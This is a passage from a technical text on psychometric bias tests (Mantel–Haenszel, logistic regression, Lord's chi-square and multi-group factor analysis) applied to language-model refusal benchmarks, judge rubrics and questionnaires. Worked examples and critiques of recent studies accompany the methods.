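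The text predicted between 4% and 32% of the variance in DIF, depending on the groups. The figure was highest for girls and boys, who had the most data, and lowest for Native American and White pupils, who had the least. Many of the influential words were subject-matter terms, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation". Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing items. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score, which would mean that the boys do better on the rest of the test. Because writing items are a minority, they are the ones flagged for DIF. But the test is meant to measure writing, so removing those items would make it worse.

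Some influential words had no such legitimate explanation. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White pupils, although names should make no difference to a test of reading or arithmetic. Other words, including "a" and "two", looked like noise. Maeda and Lu also warn that the method finds correlations, which may not be causes. If "read the following story" is correlated with DIF, deleting the phrase may not reduce it, because the cause could be that one group is better at reading stories.

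The proportion of harmless flags may be lower in other settings. The item writers followed guidelines for avoiding bias, so they had probably removed the most obvious problems before any pupil saw the test. Only about 6% of the items exceeded the threshold for noticeable DIF between girls and boys. Few safety benchmarks get a comparable review in every language or dialect people might use them in.

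The problem of minor skills carries over to refusals, however. A quarter of the HarmBench prompts ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text, and the rest cover subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. If one developer trains its models to be stricter about copyright than others do, those prompts will show DIF between developers even if every model behaves as its developer intended. Stewart and colleagues found that their flags largely disappeared when they matched models on the same type of prompt. This result fits that explanation, although they note that it doesn't rule out real differences between developers within a type.

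Language raises a similar problem. Suppose models refuse to write a joke about the king of Thailand much more often in Thai than their general caution in Thai would predict. A person who asks in Thai is more likely to live in Thailand, where insulting the king can lead to years in prison. The extra refusals may be reasonable if the standard lets a model consider the user's legal risk, and they are bias if it does not, but the DIF statistic is the same either way.

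## Tests of single items for differential functioning

A DIF test matches test-takers on a trait that can't be observed directly, so each method needs a substitute. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure groups test-takers into bands by total score, logistic regression uses the total score as a numeric predictor, and Lord's chi-square compares the item parameters of a fitted IRT model between groups. In a test of an irrelevant feature, the models answering the plain prompts are the baseline, or reference group, and the models answering the same prompts with the feature added are the focal group.

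### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Mantel and Haenszel devised their procedure in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer applied it to test items in 1988. To check one prompt, the analyst counts each test-taker's refusals over the whole test and sorts the test-takers into bands with similar totals. In band $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers in the reference group that refused the prompt and complied with it, let $C_k$ and $D_k$ be the same numbers for the focal group, and let $N_k$ be the sum of all four. The procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio:

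$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

Suppose there are three bands, with 20 test-takers from each group in each band.

| Band | Refusals without the feature | Refusals with it | $A_kD_k/N_k$ | $B_kC_k/N_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low caution | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 × 16 / 40 = 3.2 | 12 × 4 / 40 = 1.2 |
| Middle | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 14 × 10 / 40 = 3.5 | 6 × 10 / 40 = 1.5 |
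| High caution | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 × 4 / 40 = 1.8 | 2 × 16 / 40 = 0.8 |
| Sum | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The common odds ratio is 8.5/3.5 = 2.43. Among equally cautious test-takers, the odds of refusing this prompt are about 2.4 times as high without the feature as with it. ETS reports the result on its own delta scale, where one logit equals 2.35 units:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln \hat{\alpha} = -2.35 \ln 2.43 \approx -2.09$$

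The minus sign in the formula makes delta negative when the focal group is less likely to give the response coded 1, which here is a refusal.

A chi-square test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. The low band has 12 refusals in all, so if the feature made no difference at equal caution, we would expect 6 of them in the reference group. The expected numbers for the other bands are 12 and 17. The statistic compares the reference group's actual total of 40 refusals with the expected total of 35:

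$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_k A_k - \sum_k E(A_k)\right| - 0.5\right)^2}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(A_k)} = \frac{(5 - 0.5)^2}{5.92} \approx 3.42$$

The variance in each band is the product of the two group sizes and the numbers of refusals and compliances, divided by $N_k^2(N_k - 1)$. The statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so this prompt falls just short. The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which makes the test more conservative when counts are small. Without it, the statistic would be 4.22, which is significant. When significance depends on such a small correction, it is sensible to collect more data.

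A band in which every test-taker refuses adds nothing to either sum. The procedure therefore provides little information about blatantly harmful requests that almost all models refuse, however many models take the test.

The total used to match test-takers should include the prompt under study. Under the Rasch model, this total captures all the information in the responses about the trait, so two test-takers with the same total are equally likely to have refused a given prompt, whatever their caution, unless the prompt has DIF. Leaving the prompt out of the total breaks this property and can create spurious DIF when one group is more cautious on average. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, credits the result for the Rasch model to Holland and Thayer. If discrimination varies between prompts, matching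 on the total is only approximate, though the error is usually small in long tests with similar groups.

### Size classes and significance

ETS sorts items into three classes, and the table gives the thresholds in delta units, in logits (the unit used in Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*), and as odds ratios. The odds ratios apply to DIF in one direction, and their reciprocals apply to DIF in the other.

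| Class | Delta (absolute) | Logits | Odds ratio | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | under 1 | under 0.43 | under 1.53 | or not significantly different from zero |
| B, moderate | at least 1 | at least 0.43 | at least 1.53 | significantly different from zero |
| C, large | at least 1.5 | at least 0.64 | at least 1.89 | significantly larger than the threshold for B |

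Flagging an item requires a difference that is both large and statistically significant, because either criterion can mislead by itself. In a small sample, chance alone can produce large odds ratios. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference is significant, and running a model thousands of times easily produces a sample that large.

The example prompt has a delta of −2.09, well beyond the size threshold for class C. *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?* gives the statistical condition for C as a 95% confidence interval with a lower end above 1.53. The interval here runs from about 1.04 to 5.7, so the prompt is not in C. The chi-square test rules out B as well, which leaves class A. The interval, which comes from a slightly different formula, just excludes 1 and would put the prompt in B. With four times as many test-takers and the same proportions, the prompt would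 be in C. "Negligible" is therefore a poor name for class A in small studies, where the label often means only that the evidence is weak.

The classes also depend on the choice of scale. *An Analytic Comparison of Effect Sizes for Differential Item Functioning* (DeMars, 2011) shows that a threshold for a large effect in log-odds has no fixed equivalent in probabilities. For example, a shift of 0.64 logits can lower a refusal rate from 99% to about 98%. This is a small change in probability, but it nearly doubles the share of dangerous requests that the model helps with, from 1% to 1.9%. The odds ratio is therefore probably the better guide for rare failures.

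### Logistic regression

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure estimates one odds ratio for all bands, so opposite differences at high and low trait levels can cancel. Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Mantel-Haenszel Procedures*, note that it is not designed to detect non-uniform DIF. For example, the earlier painkiller question's discrimination fell from 3 to 1 in translation. With 20 test-takers per group in each band, about 1, 10 and 19 would refuse in English and 5, 10 and 15 in translation. The two sums in the Mantel–Haenszel formula are then equal, so the odds ratio is exactly 1 and delta is 0.

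Swaminathan and Rogers had proposed a remedy in 1990. Let $T$ be a test-taker's total score and let $G$ be 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The analyst fits three regressions to the responses to one item:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_0:\ & \mathrm{logit}\,P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T \\
M_1:\ & \mathrm{logit}\,P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G \\
M_2:\ & \mathrm{logit}\,P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 TG
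\end{aligned}$$

If $M_1$ fits significantly better than $M_0$, the groups differ on the item at equal totals, which is uniform DIF. If $M_2$ fits significantly better than $M_1$, the size of the difference depends on the total, which is non-uniform DIF. Each comparison uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

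With the bands coded −1, 0 and 1, the worked example gives $\beta_2 = -0.89$, almost equal to $-\ln 2.43$. On the painkiller question, $\beta_2$ in $M_1$ is zero, but adding the interaction gives a statistic of 6.8, well above 3.84. Logistic regression therefore detects the change that Mantel–Haenszel missed in the same 120 responses.

Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, explains that the Mantel–Haenszel chi-square is nearly identical to the score test of $\beta_2$ when the logistic regression has a separate intercept for each band. Entering the total as a number instead requires fewer parameters but assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the total.

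Swaminathan and Rogers originally compared $M_0$ directly with $M_2$ to look for both kinds of DIF at once. Paek simulated 41-item tests and found that testing for each kind separately detects more DIF. When matched groups differed by about 10 percentage points on an item, the separate test for uniform DIF detected it 39% of the time with 100 test-takers per group, 65% with 200 and 95% with 500. The combined test detected it about 32% of the time with 100 per group. Non-uniform DIF was harder to detect: even when an item's discrimination in one group was half that in the other, the separate test detected it only about 30% of the time with 100 per group.

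These rates matter because studies of language models rarely have more than about 100 models, and Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models with 11. If a study of that size finds no DIF, it has mostly ruled out very large effects.

Regression also extends easily to graded judgments. Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, presents it as a single framework for yes-or-no and ordinal scores. For a judge that grades from 1 to 5, the analyst models the probability of scoring at least 2, at least 3 and so on, instead of the probability of refusal, and gives each threshold its own intercept. The terms for total, group and interaction work as before.

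### Lord's chi-square

Lord's method compares the item's curves directly. The analyst fits the two-parameter model separately in the two groups and then uses anchor items to put both sets of estimates on one scale. For each item, let $v$ hold the differences between the groups:

$$v = \begin{pmatrix} \hat{a}_F - \hat{a}_R \\ \hat{b}_F - \hat{b}_R \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \chi^2 = v^{\top}(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_F)^{-1} v$$

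Here $R$ and $F$ denote the reference and focal groups. Each $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the estimates of $a$ and $b$ in that group, which describes how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors vary together. The statistic has two degrees of freedom, so it is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 5.99. It can detect uniform DIF through differences in $b$ and non-uniform DIF through differences in $a$.

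Under the Rasch model only the difficulties can differ, and the test reduces to

$$z = \frac{\hat{b}_F - \hat{b}_R}{\sqrt{SE_F^2 + SE_R^2}}$$

If a prompt has a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 1.1 in Thai, each with a standard error of 0.3, then $z = 0.9/0.42 \approx 2.1$, which is just above the usual threshold of 1.96.

Comparing parameters avoids the approximation of matching on total scores, but the conclusions depend on the fitted model. If one group is much more cautious than the other, the two fits will cover different parts of the response curve. They can then produce different parameters for an item without DIF if the curve doesn't have the assumed shape. The two-parameter version also needs many test-takers, because discrimination is hard to estimate.

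The Rasch version can do better than Mantel–Haenszel in small samples. *DIF detection* compares the two approaches on differences between men and women. Both found DIF with 1,000 people per group, but only the Rasch comparison still found it in random subsamples of 100 per group. The Mantel–Haenszel statistics varied less than theory predicts, which suggests that the test is too cautious. The continuity correction is one likely reason.

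### When the same models are in both groups

All three formulas assume that the groups contain different test-takers, as they do in a school test. But when researchers add a feature to a prompt, they usually give both versions to the same models, so each response in one group is paired with a response in the other. A model with average general caution may still be unusually likely to refuse a particular prompt, and it will then tend to refuse both versions.

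Suppose the 60 test-takers in the worked example are the same 60 models with and without the feature, and none of them changes band. Refusals fell from 40 to 30. This could have happened because 10 models switched from refusing to complying and none switched back, or because 17 switched to complying and 7 switched to refusing. The Mantel–Haenszel table is the same in both cases, but the evidence that the feature has an effect is much stronger in the first. If the feature had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. All 10 switches would then go the same way in about 1 in 500 studies, while a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would occur in about 1 in 16.

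McNemar's test compares the number of switches in each direction. It is a valid DIF test in this example only because the models' general caution did not change. If the feature had made every model less cautious, the switches on one prompt would reflect both that general change and any DIF. The analyst can separate the two by adjusting for each model's total in each version, while allowing for the dependence between its two responses. The bootstrap is a simple way to allow for this dependence. It draws models at random with replacement, keeps each model's two response sets together, and repeats the analysis on each resample. The spread of the results gives the standard error. In the Rasch version of Lord's test, the analyst can instead subtract twice the covariance of the two difficulty estimates inside the square root.

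An analyst who ignores positive correlation between partners will overestimate the standard error and miss real DIF. Other kinds of dependence make the standard error too small, so the analyst will flag items that reflect the habits of a few models. For example, if a study enters 20 runs of one model as 20 test-takers, a quirk of that model counts 20 times. Models fine-tuned from the same base also share quirks.

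### Testing hundreds of items

A 5% significance test applied to 400 prompts will flag about 20 of them even if none has DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* concludes that when an analysis flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of the flags could be false.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 400 prompts, a prompt is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.000125. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%, but in a study with 100 models the tests would miss most real DIF.

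The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags instead. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and flags the items at that rank and below. With $q = 0.05$, about 5% of the flags or fewer should be false on average. Suppose ten prompts have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five values above 0.05. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The procedure flags four prompts, compared with two under Bonferroni and five with no correction.

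Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* lists test length, sample size and differences between the groups' averages among the factors that affect the rate of false flags. To account for these factors, researchers can simulate their own cutoffs. They fit a model that allows a trait shift between the groups but no DIF, generate perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets from it, and run the entire analysis on each, including the choice of anchors. They then record the largest DIF statistic in each dataset and use the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff, so that only 5% of datasets without DIF will have any item flagged. The cutoffs will still be wrong if the simulation doesn't reproduce the real dependence between responses.

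Shuffling the group labels is simpler but riskier. It removes the trait shift as well as the DIF, so the artificial data may be easier to analyse than the real data.

Prompt variants can also produce too many groups to test one by one. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats each combination of prompt settings, such as the order and format of answer options, as a group. Its data cover five open-weight models and 6,005 combinations, so a separate DIF test for each combination would have only five test-takers per group. The dissertation's method, PrismEval, instead estimates an overall effect for each setting and treats what remains for each item as a random draw from a common distribution. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive to it than others. Only a small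 set of tasks had difficulty shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

### Maths and exam questions in translation

Two 2026 studies applied these tests to language models. Both measured the ability to answer questions correctly, not safety, so their flag rates can't be used to estimate the rates for refusals.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 multiple-choice exam questions in seven. They fitted a Rasch model in each language, separately for each subject area in Global MMLU, and used the questions with the steadiest difficulty ranks as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining question differed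 in difficulty from its English version, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.

On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions showed DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages, and the mean absolute shift over all tested questions was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, an average of 31.8% showed DIF, and the mean absolute shift was 1.50 logits. For a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, the shifts across both benchmarks change the probability of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for the questions flagged for DIF.

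Swahili raises the MMLU average, with DIF on 69% of questions and a mean shift of 2.67 logits. The other five languages had DIF on 21% to 27% of questions.

Chance can't explain most of this. With 100 models, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is at least 0.2 logits, even for a question that half the models answer correctly. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is then at least 0.28, and a shift of 1.14 is about four times that. But the averages overstate the true shifts somewhat, because noise adds to any mean of absolute shifts and the standard errors are larger for questions that nearly every model gets right. The same models answered in every language, so a test that treats the two fits as independent would flag too few questions. But the leaderboard that supplied the models lists many variants of the same base models, which would make the test flag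 too many.

The results by subject show how much a flag rate depends on precision. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable across languages, because the order of their difficulties changes less. Yet questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had the highest DIF rate, 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. Business questions had a larger mean shift than STEM questions (1.84 logits against 1.66) but a lower DIF rate, 33%. STEM questions probably divide the models more evenly, which makes a given shift easier to detect. A subject or language may therefore have fewer flags only because its questions are too easy for the test to work well.

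There is also good evidence of non-uniform DIF, which the test of difficulties was not designed to find. Dhar and colleagues estimated each question's discrimination on two random halves of the models within each language. The ranks of the questions correlated at 0.61 between halves, which contained different models, but only at about 0.10 between languages, where the models were the same. The language therefore strongly affects which questions separate strong models from weak ones. Dhar and colleagues did not test individual questions for non-uniform DIF, because they had no anchors with stable discrimination.

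They attribute the instability to particular questions rather than whole languages, and suggest retranslating or removing the flagged questions. But a DIF test can't rule out a large effect of the language as a whole, because it can't detect a shift that all the questions share. It also doesn't distinguish a bad translation from a good one on a subject that the models have learned less about in that language, and retranslation would fix only the bad one.

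Even this much DIF had little effect on the ranking of models on MGSM. When Dhar and colleagues chose half the questions by their difficulty in one language, the ranking of new models on those questions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking in another language, compared with 0.88 for MMLU. A question that becomes harder in Swahili becomes harder for every model, so models tested in the same language can still be compared fairly. DIF matters more when comparing results on one or a few questions between languages.

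### Exam questions for students and chatbots

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. The study, presented at an educational data mining conference in June 2026, covered a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The six chatbots were older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and each took each test 20 times.

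Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression flagged fewer, 10 on each test, because Zeinfeld and colleagues also required a minimum improvement in fit. On one chemistry question about a series of changes to a solution, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. On another, which depended on a diagram of particles, the chatbots scored 48% and the students 92%. Two chemistry experts examined the questions that logistic regression flagged. They found the chatbots did relatively well where students tend to fall for a common misconception, and relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and some long calculations.

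The labels for the Mantel–Haenszel results are probably reversed. Mantel–Haenszel flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but always in the opposite direction, and a real disagreement between the methods is unlikely to be so consistent. The regression results also match the raw scores, including those on the two chemistry questions above.

Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false flags by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students, so that there was no real difference to find. They did this 50 times each for the entrance exam and the chemistry test. They concluded that Mantel–Haenszel was too noisy to rely on, because it flagged many questions once or twice and a few as often as five times. But the flags total 67 in 2,000 checks on the entrance exam (3.4%) and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test (2.5%), fewer than a 5% significance test would produce without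 a minimum effect size. Logistic regression produced no false flags on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in at least 8 of the 50 runs each. Answers to those three were almost unrelated to students' scores on the rest of the test, and Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such questions beforehand.

The check also leaves out the most serious source of error. The random students were all different people, but the chatbot group was six systems with 20 runs each. Any six individuals will have their own strengths and weaknesses, and repeating each one 20 times makes these look like features of a whole population. A better check would pick six students at random and enter each one 20 times, with about as much variation as the chatbots showed between runs. Some gaps are so large that they would probably still show up under this check. But the study supports conclusions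 about these six chatbots much better than conclusions about chatbots in general.

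## Multi-group factor analysis of questionnaires and rubrics

DIF tests examine one item at a time, and most are designed for yes-or-no responses. But many judge models grade a text on several criteria at once, much as a person fills in a questionnaire on a five-point scale. Factor analysis models all those scores together. Multi-group factor analysis fits the same model to two or more groups and tests which parameters can be held equal across them.

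### The factor model and an invented harm rubric

For each group $g$, the model is

$$x = \nu_g + \Lambda_g \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the list of scores that one test-taker receives, and $\xi$ is the trait, written as $\theta$ in item response theory. The intercepts $\nu_g$ are the expected scores when the trait is zero. The loadings $\Lambda_g$ are how many points each expected score rises per unit of the trait. The residuals $\varepsilon$ are the parts of the scores that the trait doesn't explain.

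Nobody observes $\xi$, so the software works from the averages $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_g$ of the scores:

$$\mu_g = \nu_g + \Lambda_g \kappa_g, \qquad \Sigma_g = \Lambda_g \Phi_g \Lambda_g^{\top} + \Theta_g$$

In group $g$, the trait has average $\kappa_g$ and variance $\Phi_g$, and $\Theta_g$ holds the residual variances. Two scores that both depend strongly on the trait will rise and fall together across test-takers, and the software uses this shared variation to estimate the loadings. The method therefore needs test-takers who differ on the trait. If they were all the same, $\Phi_g$ would be zero and the loadings could not be estimated from the data.

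Suppose a judge model scores several hundred chatbot replies from 0 to 10 on four criteria: how severe the harm would be, how much the reply adds to what a web search would find, how easily a reader could act on it, and how strongly it encourages the harm. The judge then scores the same replies with an apology added before the harmful text. The replies take the place of test-takers, and the trait being measured is harmfulness, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

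| Criterion | Version | Intercept | Loading | $\xi = -2$ | $\xi = 0$ | $\xi = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | both | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Added capability | both | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ease of action | plain | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Ease of action | apology | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Encouragement | plain | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Encouragement | apology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The loading for ease of action differs between the versions. When a reply starts with an apology, the judge is much worse at distinguishing a usable recipe from a vague remark. A filter that blocks replies scoring at least 7 on this criterion would block plain replies with a harmfulness of about 1.3 or more, but it would block replies with an apology only at 4 or more, which almost none reach. The average score is 5 in both versions, so the average shift is zero.

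The intercept differs for encouragement. The judge takes off one point for the apology at every level of harm but still ranks the replies correctly. Whether this is bias depends on the standard, since an apology might really make a reply less encouraging. The apology wouldn't justify a different score for ease of action, because the instructions in the reply are the same.

### Four levels of invariance

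The analyst fits a series of models, each with more parameters held equal across the groups than the one before.

| Level | What the analyst holds equal | Comparison it allows | Degrees of freedom for the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria depend on which trait | None in numbers, only that the scores have the same structure | 4 |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other variables | 7 |
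| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average trait levels | 10 |
| Strict | Residual variances as well | Observed scores, including their spread | 14 |

The degrees of freedom are the number of ways the data could contradict the model. With only three criteria, the configural model would have none and would fit any data perfectly, so a rubric needs at least four criteria to test its structure.

Analysts test loadings before intercepts because equal intercepts mean little when the loadings differ. The gap between the groups' expected scores then changes with the trait, and the difference in intercepts is only the gap at the trait level chosen as zero.

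*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* requires strict invariance for comparing average observed scores. But under the model's equations, two groups with the same average trait have the same average scores if their loadings and intercepts are equal, even if their residual variances differ. Strict invariance matters when someone applies a cutoff to individual scores, as in the earlier example of a company that publishes only answers scoring 4 or more.

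As with DIF tests, an influence that lowers each score in proportion to that score's loading shows up only as a lower average on the trait. The standard multi-group model also assumes that the groups contain different test-takers, but the two versions of the rubric data contain scores for the same replies. The usual remedy is to fit one model to all eight scores of each reply and let each criterion's residuals correlate across versions.

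### How much loss of fit is too much

Each added constraint makes the model fit a little worse, and the $\chi^2$ statistic measures this misfit. A significant rise means the constraint is probably not exactly true, and in large samples it almost never is. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) compares 4,649 boys with 4,842 girls on six questions about identity and self-efficacy. Requiring equal loadings raised $\chi^2$ by 13.5 for four constraints, which is significant at the 1% level. Requiring equal intercepts raised it significantly again, but the loss of fit was small in both steps.

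Researchers therefore also look at two indices that depend less on sample size:

$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N - G)}}$$

The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the scores are unrelated. $N$ is the total sample size and $G$ is the number of groups. A comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.95 means that the model removes 95% of the baseline's misfit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. By the most common rule, a level of invariance holds if CFI drops by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

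*Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* notes that these limits came from only a few simulation studies, none with more than two groups. Other researchers use different limits. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* cites a stricter limit of 0.002 for CFI, and reports that about 800 test-takers gave adequate power with it, while 400 were enough to detect only large violations. In the comparison of boys and girls, CFI fell by 0.0042 at the scalar step, which passes under the common limit and fails under the stricter one. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows a larger drop, up to 0.02, for equal loadings in a comparison of many countries.

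The result of the test can also depend on the model the analyst starts from. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed attitudes to military AI in nine countries. With a single factor for support, CFI fell by 0.015 at the scalar step, which fails the test. With separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses, the same answers gave a drop of 0.009, which barely passes. In both cases RMSEA improved when the researchers constrained the loadings to be equal, because its formula divides by the degrees of freedom and so favors models with fewer parameters.

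Hayduk's more basic objection, in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016), is that researchers rarely test the configural model properly. If that model's structure is wrong, a small further loss of fit is not good evidence of invariance.

Simulating cutoffs avoids the dispute over fixed ones. *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* judged the overall fit of its models partly by cutoffs simulated for those models and data. An analyst can do the same for changes in fit, as with the simulated cutoffs for DIF. Reporting the differences in points on the rating scale also helps. Both indices average over the whole questionnaire, so one badly biased criterion among 50 may barely change them.

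### Rating categories and partial invariance

The model so far treats scores as continuous. This is reasonable for a scale from 0 to 10 but poor for one with three or four grades. For ordinal ratings, the analyst assumes a continuous impression $x^*$ that follows the factor model, and thresholds $\tau$ that divide it into grades. The judge gives grade $k$ when $\tau_{k-1} < x^* \leq \tau_k$. Scalar invariance then requires the thresholds to be equal across groups.

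Thresholds can reveal a bias in one part of the scale. Suppose the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1.5 for plain replies and 2.0 for replies with an apology, and the lower thresholds are the same for both. If a reply has an expected impression of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the judge gives it a 5 50% of the time without the apology and 31% of the time with it. The apology lowers the average grade by less than 0.2, but a filter that blocks only fives lets through many more of the worst replies.

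When full scalar invariance fails, as it often does, analysts usually turn to partial invariance, letting the non-invariant loadings, intercepts or thresholds differ between groups and holding the rest equal. In the harm rubric, severity and added capability would have the same parameters in both versions, which would keep the versions on a common scale, and the other two criteria would have separate parameters for each version. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* gives the common rule that at least two items per factor need equal intercepts, but analysts need another way to identify those items. The paper also cites a simulation in which averages remained comparable with up to 80% of items non-invariant.

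*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) examines a standard four-question measure of authoritarianism that asks about raising children. Black Americans score higher on it than White Americans, but valuing a child's obedience may reflect a family's vulnerability more than a desire for social control. When Zheng fitted a partial invariance model, which let thresholds on the affected questions differ between the groups, the gap shrank but did not disappear. This model corrects only the estimated trait, so anyone who uses the ordinary total score still gets the uncorrected gap.

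### Questionnaires given to models

Factor analysis describes how scores vary across test-takers, so the meaning of its results depends on who the test-takers are. When researchers give a human questionnaire to language models, the test-takers may be repeated runs of one model, different models, or characters that a model plays.

Sühr and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-4 with people. They treat the low loading of the statement about being inventive (0.25, against 0.60 for people) as a failure of invariance, but they did not run the sequence of multi-group tests. They extracted five components from GPT-4's answers by principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, and compared the loadings with published human ones. These loadings are standardised, so they fall when test-takers differ little on the trait, as repeated runs of one model probably do. Even with the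 same raw loading and residual variance as for people, the standardised loading would fall to 0.25 if the variance in open-mindedness across runs were about 12% of the variance across people.

A second difficulty with the comparison is that GPT-4's earlier answers were in its context as it completed the questionnaire, so some of the covariance between items may come from later answers being matched to earlier ones within a run. The result is good evidence against reading GPT-4's scores as a human personality profile, but much weaker evidence about which of an item's parameters differ.

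In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treated each model as one individual. They did not run a factor analysis, because they saw no clear way to draw a proper sample of models. Instead, they checked reliability and validity directly. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 human participants. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B on 28% of the racism items.

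The scores related to each other roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47, but with 17 models the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.78. The scores did not predict behaviour when Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and White users, and advise on moral dilemmas. For sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth in its letters for women. Each trait had only one behavioural task, so a different task might give a different result, but the data do not support using the questionnaires to screen models.

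The human questionnaires might be to blame. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. Contreras found five factors, including guardedness, and they were almost the same in each half of the runs. Both halves contained the same 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently but doesn't show that new models would have the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time is a better check, and most of the factors remained.

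A confirmatory model in which each item depends on one factor fitted very badly, with a CFI of 0.528. Any invariance test that started from this model would be open to Hayduk's objection. Self-reported guardedness also correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings of the models' replies, although people and judge models agreed well about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

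Models' answers to different questionnaires may have a general way of responding to questionnaires in common. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models in the scores. This component was related to how readily a model claims to have experiences and, in the opposite direction, to how socially desirable an answer is. Two models could therefore differ on an empathy scale mainly because one was trained not to talk about feelings.

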